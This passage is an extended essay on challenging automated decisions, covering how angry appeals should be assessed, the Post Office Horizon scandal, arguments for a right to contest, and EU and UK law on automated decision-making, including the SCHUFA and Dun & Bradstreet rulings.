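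Holm's letter supports both. When she calls the signatory a coward, she seems to want to humble him. When she complains that the machine has never met her, she seems to want somebody to see what the refusal did to her. But even if Nussbaum is entirely right, her criticism concerns what Holm wants and how she ought to feel, not whether Holm repaid the car loan.

Glen Pettigrove, whom Srinivasan also discusses, raises a stronger objection here, that anger tends to impair people's ability to reason about evidence. An angry applicant may misread the refusal, forget a missed payment or see malice in a typing error. A lender therefore has good reason to check what she says before acting on it, but it should do the same for calm applicants.

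People also remember selectively when they have $9,000 at stake, whether or not they are angry. This is the best argument for discounting what appellants say, but their objections are still informative if people with a real error on file object more often than people without one. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, and 100 of them have a false debt on their files. Half of those 100 object. Of the other 900, one in ten objects anyway, out of disappointment or a bad memory. The lender receives 140 objections, and 50 of them, or 36%, are correct. If the lender instead checked the files of 140 refused applicants at random, it would expect to find only 14 errors.

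An objection that comes with a document is even more likely to be correct. If 45 of the 50 correct objectors enclose a closing statement, and five of the mistaken ones enclose a statement for a different loan, then 90% of the objections with a document are correct.

If half the people in each group write angrily, there are 25 + 45 = 70 angry letters, and 25 of them are correct, which is 36% again. Anger is therefore not evidence either way in this example. It could be evidence in real life if people with a genuine error wrote more angrily than others, or less. A lender would have to measure that, and would gain little by doing so, because an officer can open the loan record and check for the error directly.

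A last worry is that people plead strategically. If officers respond to distress, applicants learn to display it, and they can ask a language model to write the display. Applicants who know that officers penalise distress will send something measured instead. Either policy favours people who know how the office works, just as Pruitt gained an advantage over Marek when his letter moved a loan officer. The remedy is to give an appeal's tone no weight, which rules out both the penalty for rudeness and the bonus for sympathetic appeals. People who worry about emotional dismissal do not always acknowledge that the bonus has to go too.

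### Check the ground and leave the tone alone

These arguments lead to a fairly simple test. The organisation should find the ground of the challenge and check it, and should neither credit nor discount the tone. For an officer with a letter on her desk, this means five things:

1. Write each claim in the letter as a plain sentence, without the insults or the pleading.
2. Work out what would show the claim to be true or false, and who has that evidence.
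3. Look at the evidence, or ask the applicant for it if only she has it.
4. Decide on the result and answer every claim.
5. Before replying, consider whether a letter in the opposite tone with the same claims would have received the same work and the same answer.

Applied to some sentences Holm might have written, it looks like this:

| In the letter | The claim | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Can none of you read? I paid that car off." | The file lists a debt that no longer exists. | Look at the closing statement. |
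| "Only an idiot would judge a gardener by January." | The policy says twelve months' income and the software used one. | Compare the policy with the calculation. |
| "I broke my hip, not that a machine would care." | The missed payments had a cause that has passed. | Ask for a hospital letter and see how similar borrowers repaid. |
| "You people have always despised my street." | The rule counts her neighbours' defaults against her. | Send it to someone who can change the rule. |

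The last row is the hardest, because no document will settle whether the rule is fair. But the test at least stops the officer from treating a policy question as an outburst.

Sometimes feelings are part of the grounds for an appeal. If a person claims compensation for psychological injury, the officer has to assess her distress as one of the facts in dispute. A claimant whose landlord will evict her tomorrow should go to the front of the queue because of the deadline, whether she sounds upset or calm. The test does not oblige anyone to put up with threats. Once the lender has checked a claim and explained the result, it need not check again just because the claimant repeats the same claim more forcefully.

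The test works badly for someone who writes only "This is wrong and you know it." She may have no grounds, or she may have grounds she cannot state because the lender has told her nothing about how it decided. Fricker has a separate term, hermeneutical injustice, for people who cannot understand or describe a wrong because society has not given them the concepts for it. Symons and Alvarado apply the term to people facing opaque scores. Their example is Rodriguez, who had to work out the effect of a questionnaire from other prisoners' answers. An officer who receives such a letter should reply with the main facts on file and ask which are wrong before concluding that there is nothing to check.

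### The Post Office Horizon case

The best-documented British example of people losing disputes over a computer's output did not involve AI. The sub-postmasters who ran Post Office branches kept their accounts on Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. Errors in the software made money appear to be missing. Many sub-postmasters lost their livelihoods after repaying losses that had never occurred, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

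Others were prosecuted. Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, put the number of people wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 at about 1,000. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* gives about 1,000 prosecutions, of which 50 to 60 did not end in conviction, consistent with the Law Gazette's figure of more than 900 convictions. About 236 people went to prison.

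A rule of evidence helped the prosecutors. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* paraphrases the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it is not. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that this section served "no useful purpose", and its repeal took effect in 2000, as the Law Gazette recounts.

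In 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission that it would find prosecutions difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. Thimbleby, a computer scientist writing for the Bar Council, gives more innocent reasons for the presumption's appeal: computers do such impressive things that people naturally assume they are reliable, and courts save time by not going into the technical details.

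In principle this was the milder rule, under which the computer's record stands until someone shows it to be wrong. But a sub-postmaster who wanted to show that needed evidence of Horizon's faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Her denial alone could not set her apart from a thief, who would also deny taking the money. The Post Office could also see a pattern across cases that a court trying one defendant could not. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) counts 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, most of them after Horizon first went into use in 1996. From 1999 to 2015 there were more than 50 a year. This roughly sixfold rise meant that either sub-postmasters had become far more dishonest or something else had changed.

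The sub-postmasters overcame the presumption by acting together. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, 555 of them took the Post Office to the High Court. In 2019, in Bates v Post Office, the court found that Horizon contained errors and defects that could cause apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. The claimants settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

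In the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, Williams found that some senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon was capable of error. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through. The volume covered the victims and their compensation, and Williams left blame for later. By the end of September 2026, redress schemes had paid more than £1.7 billion to over 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Police had identified 53 people of interest by May 2026 and hoped to send files to prosecutors in early 2028.

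Reform of the presumption has been slower. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in 2025. In response, the research project Probable Futures proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution and matching scrutiny to the type of system, with the closest scrutiny for complex probabilistic ones. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have removed the presumption and brought back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In a briefing on the bill (2026), the legal charity JUSTICE supported the change and said that AI and deepfakes made it more urgent.

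Ministers have resisted changing the burden of proof, arguing that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a change could hold up prosecutions. In a speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron countered by asking how the law can leave computer evidence above question if it is so pervasive. The presumption was still in place when the Lords returned to the bill in March 2026. One peer who had met the minister believed she would address it through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. In the same debate, Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch would make her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, dated 29 June, amended Part 18, on help for witnesses, and Part 24, on trials in magistrates' courts, but none of the parts between them.

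Restoring section 69 would not prevent every such case. According to DIGIT, the government says that the convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence about Horizon, and that no change to the presumption can protect a defendant from a party that misleads the court. This is a fair point about the Post Office, but it is also a reason to put the burden on whoever holds the records, since a prosecutor who has to show that a system works must at least produce something for the defence to question.

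### Disbelieved as dishonest

Horizon, which often comes up in arguments about automated decisions, should not be cited as an example of challenges being dismissed as emotional. Prosecutors accused the sub-postmasters of dishonesty, and the convictions were for theft, fraud and false accounting. Some officials may also have thought individual sub-postmasters careless with money or hysterical on the telephone, but a conviction for theft is not evidence that they did.

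The Post Office used the same reasoning against sub-postmasters, with "she would say that, she took the money" in place of "she would say that, she's upset" at the fourth step. It treated the computer as more credible than the person and explained her objection by something about her, so it learned nothing from the objection. The same remedy applies, because checking the grounds for the objection would have exposed Horizon's faults whatever the investigators thought of the sub-postmasters.

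The philosophical literature on AI gives little direct evidence that organisations dismiss challengers as emotional. In Symons and Alvarado's account, Rodriguez and his supervisor lost because officials trusted a score more than they trusted either man, and emotion was not the stated reason. *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* describes a hypothetical case in which an automated system rejects an asylum seeker's truthful story, and argues that machine learning performs worst in statistically rare circumstances. Quaresmini and colleagues say that research on algorithmic fairness rarely measures epistemic injustice of any kind, and they try out their own measures on a simulated recommendation system.

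The fear that legitimate appeals get dismissed as emotional rests on two claims that have better evidence than the fear itself. People do use words like "bitter" and "emotional" to avoid answering an objection, and organisations do trust a computer's record over the testimony of the person it concerns. The two could plausibly combine when someone gets upset about an AI decision, but it would take an experiment to find out how often they do. Studies of how readily people accept a refusal from an AI system can't settle this, because they examine the person refused and not the office that reads her complaint. A direct test would send complaints officers pairs of letters with the same facts and documents, one calm and one furious, and tell half of the officers that an AI system had made the decision and the other half that a colleague had. The results would support the fear if the furious letters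 did worse, and worse still when officers believed an AI system had made the decision.

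## The case for a right to contest automated decisions

Supporters of a right to contest automated decisions give several arguments for it, and these arguments support different rights. Someone who cares only about accuracy would keep appeals only if they find mistakes, while someone who cares about dignity may want a person to make the decision even if the machine is always right.

### What the applicant knows and the system lacks

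The simplest argument is that the person affected often has information that would improve the decision. Holm knows that she paid off the car loan, but if her file still lists the debt, no improvement to the lender's model will reveal this. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (2024, later reprinted in *Challenging the Machine*), Landau, Dempsey and colleagues extend the argument to facts that nobody thought to collect. If the law grants a treatment whenever it is a "medical necessity", programmers have to choose which signs of necessity the system looks for. A patient should be able to show a reviewer other signs, because the programmers' list is not the legal test.

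This argument supports what administrative lawyers call merits review. *Designing for Contestation* explains that a merits reviewer looks at the facts, law and policy to determine whether the decision was right. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the process was lawful, so it may miss a wrong figure.

The accuracy argument fails if appeals rarely find errors. It can fail sooner if reviewers add errors of their own, as Huq fears. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of the wrong decisions that reach her and mistakenly reverses 10% of the right ones. Her effect depends on how many of the challenges are justified:

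| Challenges | Wrong decisions among them | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions reversed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50 | 40 | 9 | 31 more correct decisions |
| 140 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 5 fewer correct decisions |

If q is the share of challenged decisions that are wrong, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she does more good than harm only when 0.8q > 0.1(1 − q), or q > 1/9. Her overturn rate alone doesn't show whether q is above 1/9. In the second row she overturns 21 of 140 decisions, and although that 15% rate looks reasonable, most of her reversals are mistakes.

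The 10% figure would vary with the ground of the challenge. A reviewer who compares a closing statement with a loan record will almost never reverse a correct decision, but one who has to judge whether a broken hip excuses missed payments could easily do so. The accuracy argument is therefore stronger for a right to contest recorded facts and misapplied rules than for a general right to ask someone to reconsider a decision.

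Reviews also cost money. At $30 each, the 140 reviews in the first row cost $4,200, or about $135 for each of the 31 additional correct decisions. If Holm's corrected score were 0.84, the lender could expect to earn $360 on her $9,000 loan, so a review could pay for itself even without counting the van's value to her. The reviews in the second row would be a waste at any price. But Landau and colleagues point out that a challenge to a single decision can uncover a systemic error and save money in the long run. If Holm's complaint leads the lender to a data supplier that never records paid-off loans, one review could correct thousands of files.

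### A hearing before the loss

A second argument, from American constitutional law, is that the state should hear people before it takes something important from them. New York City stopped John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing, and he and others sued. The Supreme Court ruled in their favor in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), as Steven Bellovin recounts in his slides *contestability and law*. A hearing after the payments stop does little for someone who cannot buy food in the meantime.

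Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. It told judges to weigh the claimant's interest, the risk of error along with the probable value of extra procedure, and the government's interest, including cost.

Twentieth-century administrative law gave people notice and a hearing when an agency decided their own case, and a chance to comment when it made a general rule. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argues that automation undermines these protections. An automated system can make rules and decide individual cases at the same time, without the safeguards that applied to either. When programmers alter a rule while turning it into code, the program applies the new version to everybody, though the public never sees it.

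A claimant who asks for a hearing may also have received a notice that doesn't explain the decision well enough for her to answer it. According to Citron, the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so nobody could check how they had reached a result. Hearing officers also tend to assume that a computer is right. An expert could explain to them how the program works and where it goes wrong, but Citron expects the *Mathews* test to rule this out as too expensive.

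Suppose a program has cut a claimant's benefits by $3,000, an expert would charge $50,000 to examine the code, and there is a 10% chance that the expert would find a fault that explains the cut. The expected benefit to the claimant is $300, so a judge who looks only at her case will refuse to pay for the expert. But if the same code cut the benefits of 2,000 people by the same amount, the expected benefit is $600,000. If 2,000 judges each consider only one claimant, they will all refuse, and nobody will examine the code.

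Citron's remedy, which she calls technological due process, includes better notice and better protection at hearings. It also requires officials to look for faults themselves, because they can no longer rely on claimants and their opponents to expose them in argument. Landau and colleagues would bar contractors from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. They would also require that a system be able to reproduce a past decision from the same inputs, so an agency that has updated its software since refusing a claimant must have kept the old version.

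Hearings cause delay, and if the agency keeps paying in the meantime, some of the money will go to people who were never entitled to it. How much this matters depends on which mistake is harder to undo. The agency can try to recover an overpayment, but a family that misses its rent because payments stopped can't go back and pay on time. Holm never had the loan, so the lender has no payments to continue while it considers her challenge. The delay mostly harms Holm, who needs a van before the spring, so a right to contest would help her little unless the lender had to answer by a deadline.

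A low overturn rate weakens the due process argument less than the accuracy argument, because a person can have a claim to be heard even if she turns out to be wrong. But the American constitutional right to due process binds governments, and Holm applied to a private lender. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, offers a reason that also covers companies. He argues that people judge power by whether its holders use it rightfully, and that accuracy alone is not enough to establish that. He draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get reasons they can understand. Abiri would therefore guarantee an impartial "second look", with published timelines and remedies that can change the rules as well as the outcome.

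Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully, so a company might gain legitimacy by offering courteous appeals that never change anything. Abiri guards against this by requiring effective redress, but then the case for appeals again depends partly on whether they correct mistakes. He also accepts that good appeals can justify how a social media company moderates speech without justifying why it should have so much power over speech.

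### Acting for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a computer model to evaluate its teachers and help decide whom to dismiss. Teachers who were fired could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, who taught maths, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, discusses her question alongside Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which Josef K. is prosecuted without learning the charge or the rules, so he can neither obey the law nor defend himself.

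K. lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, a cluster of abilities that people need to look after their interests within an institution. It includes having some say in the rules, planning one's conduct to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. These abilities matter most in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid. She counts some private institutions among these because they distribute goods that people need as a matter of justice. She gives fair access to credit as an example of an interest that arises in societies built on private property. A single online lender is easier to avoid than a court, but if every lender buys the same faulty record, Holm cannot avoid the error by applying to another lender.

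Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. For her argument to succeed, the right must meet all three of the account's conditions: it must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that are tolerable to everyone affected.

Without an explanation, the most obvious basis for a challenge is evidence of wrongdoing. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw grounds for a discrimination complaint and filed one. His father could do this without an explanation, but Vredenburgh asks us to imagine other Kyles, whose fathers are not lawyers. Most of them would not know what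 the test was supposed to measure or that using it might be unlawful. She therefore wants employers to state the rule and their reasons for thinking it appropriate, which she calls a normative explanation. A causal explanation is more useful for recourse, because it tells people what they would generally have to do to get a better result.

A simple explanation of an automated decision may leave out too much to be useful, while a detailed one may make sense only to experts. Tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers owe people only a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, with free help from experts. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) notes that her requirements are stricter for decisions that distribute harms or entitlements than for those that distribute benefits.

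The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to an explanation. According to MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a research group's notice of their article, they consider such a right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Holm could contest the car loan without knowing anything about the lender's model, which partly supports their view. But their objections don't count against a right to contest. If anything, Vredenburgh's argument depends on such a right, because Josef K. would hardly be better off if the court told him the charge and then refused to hear his answer.

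Some people will use what they learn about the rules to game them. Vredenburgh gives the example of university rankings that count recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, so universities can build gyms to rise in the rankings without making students better off. Her solution is to tell people what causes the desired outcome and leave out the signs that merely accompany it. If clearing debts makes borrowers more likely to repay, a lender can publish this, because applicants who act on it become better borrowers. If people who apply before noon happen to repay more often, publishing that would lead applicants to apply earlier without making them more likely to repay.

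Her solution doesn't stop anyone from lying in an appeal or sending hundreds of them. Landau and colleagues mention the risk that AI bots will flood public consultations, and a language model can write a groundless appeal as easily as a comment. A fee would discourage such appeals but also exclude people who cannot afford it. The lender could instead require each appeal to name a ground, ask for whatever evidence the applicant has, and refuse to review the same ground twice unless there is new information.

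Behm's father also illustrates the objection that well-off people will use the right most. Lévesque argues in *Analog Privilege* that elites already escape automated systems and get personal treatment instead. In one of her examples, predictive systems flag poor families for possible child mistreatment when they seek publicly funded mental health care, but don't detect families who pay for private therapists. If human review goes only to people with lawyers and free time, it will be another such privilege. Landau and colleagues describe the obstacles for everyone else, including confusing paperwork, a shortage of free legal help, and the need to take time away from work or from caring for relatives. They want agencies to simplify the process and make it usable for people with different languages, incomes and levels of education.

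Even with simpler forms, some people will be more likely to appeal than others. Abolishing appeals would not remove this inequality, since people who know the lender's director could still ask him privately to reconsider. An organisation can do more by correcting each error found on appeal for everyone it affected, including those who never appealed.

### Someone who bears the moral weight

The arguments from accuracy, due process and self-advocacy all give some weight to the chance that a decision is wrong. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, considers what people lose even when the machine is right. She focuses on grave decisions, such as a life sentence or a refusal to cover life-saving treatment. She thinks a person facing such a decision deserves to have it made by someone who understands what it means for them.

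Susienka's argument uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect people owe one another simply as moral agents. To show it, a judge has to look at the defendant's circumstances, endorse the sentence as her own judgement and face its consequences. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She argues that an AI system cannot bear it, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. A judge who only reports the system's answer does not bear it either. Judges and doctors already have duties to the people before them, so when they hand over a decision, they fail to do something they specifically owed those people.

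The argument doesn't depend on finding errors, but its proponents have to explain why a human rubber stamp would be any better than an automated decision. Suppose an insurer's system correctly concludes that a policy does not cover a dying patient's treatment. The insurer could send the refusal automatically, have a doctor sign it as one of 60 that hour, or have a doctor read the file, check that the refusal is right and phone the patient to explain it. The patient gets the same answer each time, but only the doctor who reads the file and calls takes on any of the burden of refusing a dying patient.

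Susienka accepts that a signature is not enough. She doubts that people assigned to supervise a system will often override it, given the pressure to conform. She also cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they only partly control. This implies a right to a person's attention, which is harder to enforce than a right to a signature. An insurer can require its doctors to read the file, speak to the patient and give reasons in their own names, but it cannot make them care. Those duties would still rule out 60 refusals an hour. Much human decision-making that involves no computer would also fail to meet them, such as when a judge sentences from a table without looking at the defendant.

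A large difference in accuracy could undermine this argument, though a low overturn rate does not. If the insurer's system wrongly refused 2 in every 100 patients entitled to treatment, and doctors deciding for themselves wrongly refused 6, requiring doctors to decide would mean four more wrongful refusals in every 100. Few patients would accept that in exchange for a telephone call. Susienka allows that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that someone who has suffered from biased officials may prefer an AI judge. These concessions make dignity one consideration among several, so the case for a human decision weakens as the machine's advantage grows. She counts Huq among the supporters of a right to a human decision, although he proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

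Susienka's reasoning also favours having a human make the gravest decisions from the start, rather than offering an appeal afterwards. A patient who gets an automated refusal in March and speaks to a doctor in May has lived for two months with a decision that no person made. Susienka suggests that the gravest cases concern liberty, health and relationships, which probably excludes a loan for a van, but she leaves the exact boundaries to public deliberation.

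Susienka also worries about the officials who no longer make the decisions. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the person in front of her has an occasion to ask whether the law is right. Without such occasions, officials may lose both the habit of asking and the sense that they are responsible for the answer. This matters because somebody has to recognise that objections like Holm's complaint about her neighbourhood are questions about the rule.

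### Kaminski and Urban's proposal

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) made the most detailed US proposal for a right to contest automated decisions. American reformers were then concentrating on the systems themselves, favouring audits and assessments of their likely effects before use. Kaminski and Urban support this kind of regulation but also want an individual right. They model the right on due process, but would extend it to private companies and adapt it to decisions made quickly and in large numbers.

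Their reasons combine several of the earlier arguments. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, a 2025 article that summarises their proposal, argues that contestation corrects errors and injustices, protects fairness and consistency, and makes the system and its results more legitimate. Regulating systems can achieve some of this, but regulation deals with averages and foreseen problems, so it can miss a debt recorded wrongly in one applicant's file.

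Kaminski and Urban classify contestation procedures along two axes. One is how much the law settles in advance. A contestation rule spells out details such as deadlines and the form of a complaint, whereas a contestation standard says only that people may contest and leaves the details to later decision-makers, who may be the companies themselves. The other axis is whether the law also gives people substantive rights to rely on. A purely procedural law tells them how to complain, and a substantive one adds grounds on which they are entitled to win. For Holm's lender, the four types might look like this:

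| | Procedure only | Procedure and substantive rights |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Applicants may object within 60 days, and the lender must answer within 30. | The same deadlines apply, and the lender must remove any debt that the applicant shows she has paid. |
| Standard | Applicants may contest a refusal. | Applicants may contest a refusal that relies on inaccurate or unfair information. |

Kaminski and Urban compare four existing procedures: the right to contest in European data protection law, the US system for disputing credit card charges, the US system for removing copyrighted material from websites, and Europe's "right to be forgotten".

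Each type has weaknesses. A rule can set the lender a deadline for answering Holm, but its drafters have to anticipate the disputes. A standard can cover disputes that nobody anticipated, but until a court objects, the lender might satisfy it with an email address that somebody checks once a month. Procedural rights alone would do little for Holm's complaint about her neighbourhood, because the lender could meet every deadline and then reply, correctly, that nothing forbids it to count her neighbours' defaults against her. Substantive rights would help her, but legislators would first have to agree on what a fair lending rule is.

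According to research described in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, an effective procedure of any type should include meaningful notice, an explanation, an opportunity for human review and a way to correct wrong or unjust results. The article also argues that the system's operator should have to show that a decision was fair, so that the person contesting it does not have to prove it unfair. This would have helped the sub-postmasters, who were trying to disprove records that others controlled. The burden is often modest for a lender, which can answer a question about a debt by opening the file and can give the same justification of its neighbourhood rule to every applicant who questions it.

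The remaining objection is that individual appeals leave faulty systems in place. Edwards and Veale (2018) make a similar criticism of the right to an explanation in *Enslaving the Algorithm*. They argue that it puts the burden of challenging bad decisions on the people affected, and that very few people have used the older right to request their own data. An explanation of one result may not reveal that a system is biased, and a remedy often comes too late for the person who sought it. The objection predates AI. Soon after *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that fair hearings would not be enough to make an agency's decisions accurate and called for a system of quality assurance, according to a 2025 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

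This is a good objection to relying on appeals alone, which Kaminski and Urban do not propose, but a weaker one to having appeals at all, because they can supply information that quality control needs. Landau and colleagues want agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may indicate a fault serious enough to justify redesigning or withdrawing the system. A low rate is less informative, because people who don't know a computer decided their case, or don't know how to object, won't be counted.

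Some faults also can't be seen from a single case. Holm can show that she has paid her debts, but not how the lender treats her neighbourhood. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. If 300 of Holm's neighbours contested the rule together, they could compare their scores with those of similar applicants elsewhere, and a successful challenge would also help neighbours who never complained.

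## What the law grants people who challenge a decision

The European Union gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, and Kaminski and Urban took it as one of their models. Britain has a similar right, and a few American states require parts of such a right. Most of these laws apply only if no person played a real part in the decision, so disputes over a refusal often begin with what the human did.

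### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, has four paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on her. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision covered by this right, so Holm would have the right if she lived in the EU.

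Lawyers long disagreed about whether this paragraph bans such decisions or only lets people object to them. The difference matters because a right to object is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a computer decided her case. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled the question by treating the paragraph as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

Paragraph 2 makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable protections, or based on her explicit consent. Holm's lender would probably rely on the contract exception. European regulators have read "necessary" narrowly, so a lender that could just as well use loan officers might have trouble showing that it had to automate.

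Under paragraph 3, an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Human intervention would mean that somebody at the lender looks at Holm's case. She could express her point of view by telling the lender about her broken hip, which the form had no box for. She could contest the decision by arguing that the refusal was wrong, for instance because she had paid off the car loan.

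Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't explain how an organisation must handle a challenge, so in Kaminski and Urban's terms it is a standard rather than a rule. Article 12 gives the organisation one month to tell a person what it has done about her request, and two more months if the matter is complex.

The safeguards in paragraph 3 don't extend to decisions that a statute authorises. Such a statute must provide its own safeguards, so what a benefit claimant can do about an automated refusal depends on the country she lives in.

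Paragraph 4 allows an organisation to base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The organisation must protect the person's rights in either case. This restriction can work against an applicant who wants more of her circumstances included in the decision. If Holm sends a hospital letter to explain her missed payments, the lender would need her explicit consent before using it in a decision made by a language model alone.

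Holm can use Article 16, rather than Article 22, to get the car loan off her file. Article 16 lets anyone demand the correction of inaccurate personal data, whether a person or a program made the decision. But it covers only the record, so the lender could delete the debt and leave the refusal in place.

### What counts as human involvement

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone sign whatever the system produces. European data protection authorities said so in guidelines they endorsed in 2018, which require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. A National Law Review note for businesses warns that routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough.

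In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to four Uber drivers. Uber had deactivated their accounts after its systems flagged possible fraud, and the drivers argued that no person had meaningfully intervened. The court agreed in three of the four cases, according to the netzpolitik.org article *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber failed to show that its reviewers had enough information or the authority to change the outcome.

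The court expected Uber, which held the records, to prove that its reviewers did real work. The drivers did not have to prove what had happened inside Uber's offices. In the Horizon cases, the burden of proof fell on the sub-postmasters.

The British regulator, the ICO, and California have each written their own tests, the ICO in draft guidance and California in regulations on automated decision-making technology.

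| Test | What the person must do or have |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Enough information, and authority to change the outcome |
| ICO draft guidance | Look at the case before the decision takes effect, understand the system's limits, and have authority to depart from its output |
| California regulations | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |

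All three tests require the reviewer to have authority, and none sets a minimum review time, so some cases are hard to decide. Suppose a loan officer has full authority and the right training, and in a year she accepts 9,990 of the system's 10,000 recommendations. She may be rubber-stamping, or the system may be very good. A regulator would have to look at how she handled individual files, especially those where the evidence went against the recommendation. Experiments are better than legal tests for finding out whether reviewers with real authority catch errors.

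British law also requires an organisation, when deciding whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, to consider how far it reached that decision through profiling, according to *Article 22A*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as credit scoring does. An officer who sees little apart from Holm's score therefore has a weak claim to have made the decision herself.

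Article 22 gives people a right to contest only solely automated decisions. If a loan officer reads Holm's whole file, thinks about it for ten minutes and refuses her, Article 22 gives her no right to contest the refusal, even if the officer relied on the same false debt as the program would have. An organisation that adds a careful human to the process therefore removes its applicants' right to contest under Article 22, even though careful humans make mistakes too.

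### When one company scores and another decides

Credit agencies used to answer complaints about automated decisions by saying that they only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice considered this argument in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), named after a large German credit agency.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and to delete an entry she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. A regulator declined to act on her complaint, and she went to court.

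In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, SCHUFA could tell people like OQ that it had decided nothing, while a lender that had only the score could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges left it to the German court to determine whether German law provided a valid exception.

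The judgment doesn't specify how strongly a lender must draw on a score. In OQ's case, the German court had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If a lender instead refused 60 of every 100 low-scoring applicants after its officers had looked at all of them, the score would still matter a great deal, but it would be much less clear that the agency had made the decision.

The ruling means an applicant may have two organisations to challenge. Holm could require a credit agency to reconsider the score it gave her. But only the lender can approve the loan, and the agency cannot make the lender reconsider her application, even if it raises her score.

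### The explanation in a 10-euro phone contract

The second important ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too weak. She asked how the check worked. The Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her, but it invoked trade secrecy, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice when she tried to enforce the order.

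The Court ruled in February 2025 that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would do. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. Holm, for example, could be told "without the $6,000 debt, your score would have been 0.84".

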